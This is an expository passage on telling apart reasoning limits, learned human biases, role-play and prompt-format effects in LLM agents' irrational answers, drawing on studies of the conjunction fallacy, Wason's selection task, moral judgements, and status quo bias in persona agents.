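A simpler check counts words instead of using a judge model. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, counted kinds of words, such as those expressing positive emotion, in stories by GPT-3.5 agents with two opposite personas. From these counts, a simple classifier identified the persona 98.5% of the time when the agents wrote alone, but 66% of the time when each agent wrote in response to a story from an agent with the other persona. Word counts can therefore show that two characters are starting to sound alike, but they would not reveal an action that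 contradicts a persona, such as a vegetarian ordering meat.

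## Irrational answers: limits of reasoning or effects of the prompt

An agent may give an irrational answer for reasons unrelated to its attitudes or self-image. If it breaks a simple rule of probability, for example, the model may be unable to apply the rule, or it may be playing a person who would get the question wrong. Marking the answer wrong doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to change the prompt or the model and see whether the mistake remains.

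### Four explanations of one mistake

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the feminist bank teller, but that can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are feminists, the probabilities are 5% and 4%. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

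If an agent makes the same mistake, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The model can't do the reasoning, so it never applies the rule that two things together are at most as likely as one of them.
- The model has learned a human bias from text by people who judge probability by how well a description fits.
- The model is playing a fallible person, because the prompt asks it to answer as an ordinary participant would.
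- The form of the prompt produced the answer, for instance because the model tends to pick whichever option comes last.

The table shows what each explanation predicts when a researcher changes one thing.

| Change | Can't do the reasoning | Learned human bias | Playing a fallible person | Form of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question, keeping its meaning | Still unreliable | Same human mistake | Same mistake while the role remains | Answer may change |
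| Reorder the options | Still unreliable | Same mistake | Same mistake | Answer may follow the position |
| Remove the persona | Still unreliable | Same mistake | Mistake disappears | Little change, unless the persona's wording was the cause |
| Give the model time to reason | Helps if it lacked working steps | Mistake often fades | Mistake may stay, since the model can work out how the person would err | Effect often shrinks |
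| Use a stronger model | Mistake disappears | Mistake may grow before it fades | Mistake stays, or the imitation improves | Effect usually shrinks |

Giving a model time to reason or using a stronger model can improve answers under several of these explanations, so an improvement is weak evidence for any one of them. Removing the persona is a more informative test. The explanations can also overlap. A model may have learned a human bias only in connection with certain words. Rewording the question would then remove the bias and make it look like an effect of the question's form. Order effects are easier to separate from human bias because they can have a different origin. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces some of them to the models' design, in which each word is processed using only the words before it.

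Right answers need the same checks, since a model may have learned the solution to a famous problem without being able to solve a new one.

### Always right, then always wrong

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original conjunction problem. In an edited version with the same structure, it chose wrongly in all 500 runs and gave the wrong option an average probability of more than 97%.

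Jev had no persona, so role-play can't explain the mistake. Reversing the two options never changed its choice in either version, which rules out a simple preference for one position. The wording mattered, but the result doesn't show why. Jev may have learned the answer to the original problem without learning the rule behind it.

The result also can't show whether the mistake was human-like, because with only two options, every wrong answer is the usual human answer. Asking for two separate percentages would allow other mistakes.

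To see how general the problem was, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios and ran each 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of the runs. It was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine. This time the order of the options affected accuracy, which averaged 52% when the option combining two things came second and 40% when it came first. In two scenarios, reversing the options changed accuracy from 0% to 100%. The same kind of mistake therefore seems to have different causes in different scenarios.

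Even the eleven perfect scores don't prove that Jev applies the rule. The scenarios varied in how plausible the added detail was, and a model that picks the more plausible description would be right whenever the detail is implausible. Comparing Jev's scores on scenarios with plausible and implausible details would test whether it does this.

Jev's response to framing also fits poorly with a general humanlike bias. People take more risks when outcomes are described as losses than when the same outcomes are described as gains. In the original version of a framing problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by 34 percentage points, the same direction as in people. In an edited version, it lowered the probability by 11 points. Jev chose the safe option almost every time in both versions, so its choices alone would not have revealed the effect.

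### How older models went wrong

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave 12 tasks from cognitive psychology to seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. They ran each task ten times and recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it was human-like. An answer counted as human-like if it was correct with sound reasoning or wrong in the way people usually are.

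Most of the mistakes were not human-like. GPT-3.5 made the usual human mistake in 22% of its answers and some other mistake in 44%, compared with 4% and 15% for GPT-4. The other mistakes included bad arithmetic, contradictory logic and correct reasoning followed by the wrong final answer. Such mistakes fit a limit of reasoning better than a bias learned from humans.

The Linda problem was an exception. GPT-3.5 got it wrong nine times out of ten, and at least six of those answers made the mistake people typically make. Claude 2 got it wrong eight times, and at least seven of those answers made the same mistake. An average over 12 tasks can therefore hide a human-like bias in one of them. Bard answered correctly all ten times, but it also identified the problem by name each time.

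Answers often changed between runs. For example, GPT-4 solved the Linda problem in six of ten runs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat this inconsistency as another kind of irrationality, but they left the models' settings at their defaults, so random word choice could explain some of it.

Hagendorff and colleagues had earlier tested OpenAI's models on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. As the models grew, their typical answers went from odd mistakes to the tempting wrong answers people often give, and then to mostly correct ones with GPT-4. A stronger model can therefore seem more biased than a weaker one, perhaps because it has to understand a question well enough to be misled by it.

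### What reasoning models get right

Wason's selection task is a more recent comparison. Participants see four cards and a rule such as "if a card has an odd number on one side, the other side has an uppercase letter". The cards show 7, an even number, D and d. To test the rule, participants have to turn over the 7 and the d, because only these could show that it is false. Fewer than 10% of people choose exactly those two, but people do much better when the rule concerns a duty, such as a nurse having to wear gloves when blood is spilled.

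Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 problems of each kind for *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The table shows how often some of the models chose exactly the right cards without seeing any examples.

| Model | Rules about duties | Abstract rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100% | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8% | 60.0% |
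| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |

Three of the four reasoning models almost never failed on rules about duties, and all four did far better on abstract rules than people usually do. But like people, every model did worse on abstract rules than on rules about duties.

When Abe and colleagues asked the models not trained for reasoning to work step by step, the results were mixed. Llama's score on duties rose to 83.8%, but its score on abstract rules fell to 45.0%, and Gemma's score on duties fell to 62.5%. Comparing these models with the reasoning models doesn't isolate the effect of extra reasoning time either, because the two groups also differ in size and training.

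People often choose the cards the rule mentions and overlook a "not" in the rule. Abe and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes fit this habit, known as matching bias. That describes the weaker models fairly well, but the reasoning models' mistakes on abstract rules tended to show the opposite pattern. For example, gpt-oss-120b needlessly chose the card that satisfied the second half of the rule 25% of the time when the rule didn't name that card, and only 5% of the time when it did. A learned matching bias would make this mistake more common when the rule named the card.

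All of these are open models from 2024 and 2025, so their mistakes aren't evidence of the limits of the leading models of late 2026. Some closed models from 2025 already solved a practical version of the task, about airline passengers and their documents, almost every time. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved it in all 169 runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 162.

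### Labels, order and language

In early work, Sclar and colleagues changed formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing while keeping a prompt's meaning the same. These changes made large differences to scores, even in larger models.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found similar effects on moral choices. Models had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes would harm, answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". The table shows how many answers changed after small edits to the prompt.

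| Alteration | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 20% |
| The same descriptions, with the two labels swapped | 65% | 37% |
| The two descriptions swapped | 52% | 19% |
| Two vertical bars separate the parts of the prompt | 25% | 11% |
| The last instruction becomes a question | 69% | 11% |

A model that picked at random would change about half its answers, so Llama 2's choices carry little information about its moral views. Llama 3.1 is more consistent, but swapping the labels still changed more than a third of its answers. Some of these answers would probably change even if the prompt stayed the same, and running the original prompt twice would show how many.

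Oh and Demberg also found that an uneven set of questions can make a preference for a label look like a moral preference. In an earlier study's dilemmas, choosing "Case 1" saved the older group about three times as often as the younger one, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to value the old over the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, some of the models' apparent preferences disappeared. The models' answers were much steadier on questions without a moral conflict, which suggests that a question's form matters most when a model has no firm answer.

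Translating a prompt changes its form more thoroughly. Grander and colleagues gave three tasks to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 169 people in English, Hebrew or Russian. Two tasks were to say whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, and whether the letter R, or its equivalent, more often comes first or third in a word (third is correct in all three languages). The last was the airline version of the selection task. The table shows the share of correct answers.

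| Task | Language | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | English | 3% | 19% | 34% | 28% |
| | Hebrew | 84% | 100% | 98% | 67% |
| | Russian | 92% | 100% | 30% | 19% |
| Position of R | English | 59% | 72% | 95% | 24% |
| | Hebrew | 71% | 72% | 100% | 24% |
| | Russian | 94% | 43% | 70% | 36% |
| Airline rule | English | 84% | 93% | 100% | 19% |
| | Hebrew | 88% | 95% | 100% | 29% |
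| | Russian | 45% | 100% | 100% | 49% |

The correct choice between "yes" and "no" depends on the language. In the text collections that Grander and colleagues used, "no" is more common in English and Hebrew, and "yes" is more common in Russian. GPT-4o could score 3% in English and 92% in Russian by answering "yes" nearly every time in both, so a difference in scores doesn't mean that the model's bias changed with the language.

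The airline task is a better test because its logic and correct answer are the same in all three languages. GPT-4o solved it in most English and Hebrew runs but in fewer than half of the Russian ones, so it could do the reasoning but not reliably in Russian. Each language had only one translation, so a single phrase might explain the lower Russian score. For instance, Russian uses the same basic word for a passport and the domestic identity document, which could make the rule unclear. But the Russian-speaking participants did better than the other two groups, so the translation can't have been very confusing for people. Testing several translations would show whether the language or one particular wording caused the drop.

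### When the answer should change

A reliable model should sometimes change its answer when a prompt is reworded, because even a small rewording can change the meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 short descriptions of moral or immoral acts so that the meaning changed. Different groups of people, 374 in all, rated the original and altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

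| Description | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Took a shortcut during a marathon in order to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Ran on the course during a marathon in order to win | +1.22 | −3.90 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | +3.86 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | +3.81 |

The average rating moved by 2.20 points among people, but by only 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments. On the original descriptions, the models' average ratings correlated at least .97 with people's, so a test that used only familiar wording would not have revealed the problem.

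Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. The marathon example supports this conclusion because the altered sentence contains no error. Other items are more ambiguous. One changes "to shame him" to "to shave him", which a model might treat as a typing error, although the instructions said that odd wording was intentional. The shift was also larger in some models than in others, and GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024.

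A good test of an agent's stated attitude would use both rewordings that change only the words and rewordings that change the facts. The agent's answer should change only in the second case. An agent that condemns cheating and then condemns someone for running a race gives the same answer both times, but it isn't applying its attitude sensibly.

### Uncertainty inside the model

If form matters most when a model has no firm answer, the model's internal probabilities might show which answers are likely to move. Weihong Qi and Lerman tested a related idea in their study of health claims, in which some models gave way to contrary evidence more readily than others. They rated the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence from 1 to 4, and scored each response as

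shift towards the contrary claim / (authority × evidence)

A two-point shift on the seven-point scale scores 0.5 if authority and evidence are both 2, but only 0.125 if both are 4. A high score therefore means that the model changed its answer a lot in response to a weak case. It makes sense to account for the strength of the case, because changing an answer in response to strong evidence can be rational.

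For two open models, they also calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the seven possible ratings. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one rating and 1 when it is spread evenly over all seven. One measure was the gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal certainty (1 minus entropy). If stated confidence is 0.9 and entropy is 0.4, the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The other measure was how much entropy changed when the model was given the contrary claim.

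In Qwen3.5 9B, the confidence gap correlated .18 with the size of the shift score, while the change in entropy showed no significant correlation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the change in entropy correlated .19 with the size of the shift score, and the confidence gap showed no significant correlation. Both correlations are weak, each accounting for only 3% to 4% of the variation. Because a different measure correlated with the shift in each model, the results don't support a single explanation of why answers shift.

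Another problem with the Llama result is that the model's entropy after the contrary claim is calculated from the same probabilities as its new answer, so a change in entropy may be part of the shift rather than its cause. Uncertainty measured before the claim would be a better predictor to test. Qi and Lerman describe their results as associations and leave causes to later work.

Low uncertainty doesn't make an answer right either, as Jev's confident mistakes on the edited conjunction problem show.

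### Controls on agents with personas

Studies that run several of these controls on agents with personas are hard to find. One of the more thorough is *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), which examines status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. In chats with 1,100 people, Pilli and Nallur presented choices about a road-safety budget, an investment or two university jobs, and varied which option was already in place. They then gave agents each person's demographic details and earlier chat messages, and had the agents make the same choice.

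The agents received one of three instructions. The first called the agent a participant in a study, the second asked it to answer naturally as a human participant, and the third told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases". The table shows how strong GPT-4.1's bias was after a simple conversation. The measure, Cohen's *h*, compares two percentages and has a maximum of about 3.14.

| Choice | People | Participant | Natural human | Told to be biased |
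|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| University jobs | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

Telling the agents to be biased made them far more biased than people, even on the investment choice, where people showed no significant bias. We would expect this if the agents were role-playing, but role-play can't fully explain the bias, because GPT-4.1 still gave biased answers when the prompt contained only the choice, with no role, personal details or conversation.

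Pilli and Nallur report that GPT-4.1 reproduced the human biases with perfect precision under the two milder instructions. Their precision score measures only whether a bias was present where people showed one. On the university jobs, the agents' bias was in the same direction as people's but about six times as strong by Cohen's *h*.

The agents also made little use of the chat messages from the people they were supposed to represent. When Pilli and Nallur replaced those messages with random text as a control, the agents predicted the people's choices only slightly less well.

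Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested the same personas in different stories. Their agents investigated a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a theft, in games with the same stages and four kinds of action (reading, talking, testing and moving). Across 1,890 sessions with ten personas and three models, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the medical story and read most in the computer one. In two of the three stories, agents in most of the models tended to be less successful when they made more use of the action the story encouraged, so these habits weren't simply sensible adaptations.

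Wang and colleagues also reworded a sociable persona, replacing "conversation" and "discussion" with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making". The persona's consistency across stories, measured as a correlation, fell from .22 to .01. They call this a 95% drop, but randomly shuffled persona labels can give values as high as .33, so the persona may not have been reliably consistent to begin with. A second persona fell from .86 to .37, which is stronger evidence that concrete wording matters. But the new wording was also harder to understand, so a plain paraphrase would be a fairer test.

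Personas can also affect reasoning itself. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) compared agents with and without demographic personas irrelevant to their tasks. GPT-4o mini's scores fell by up to 19% with racial personas, and performance dropped more on tasks that needed planning than on others. A researcher who tested only the agent with a persona could mistake the low scores for a limit of the model.

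These experiments lack a simple control that would suit agents with memories. A researcher could copy the agent, including its memories, at the moment of decision, then ask one copy what its character does and the other what the most reasonable choice would be. If the second copy answers correctly and the first doesn't, the model can do the reasoning, and the mistake probably comes from the role. If both make the same mistake, the researcher can reword the question and reorder the options to see whether the mistake persists.
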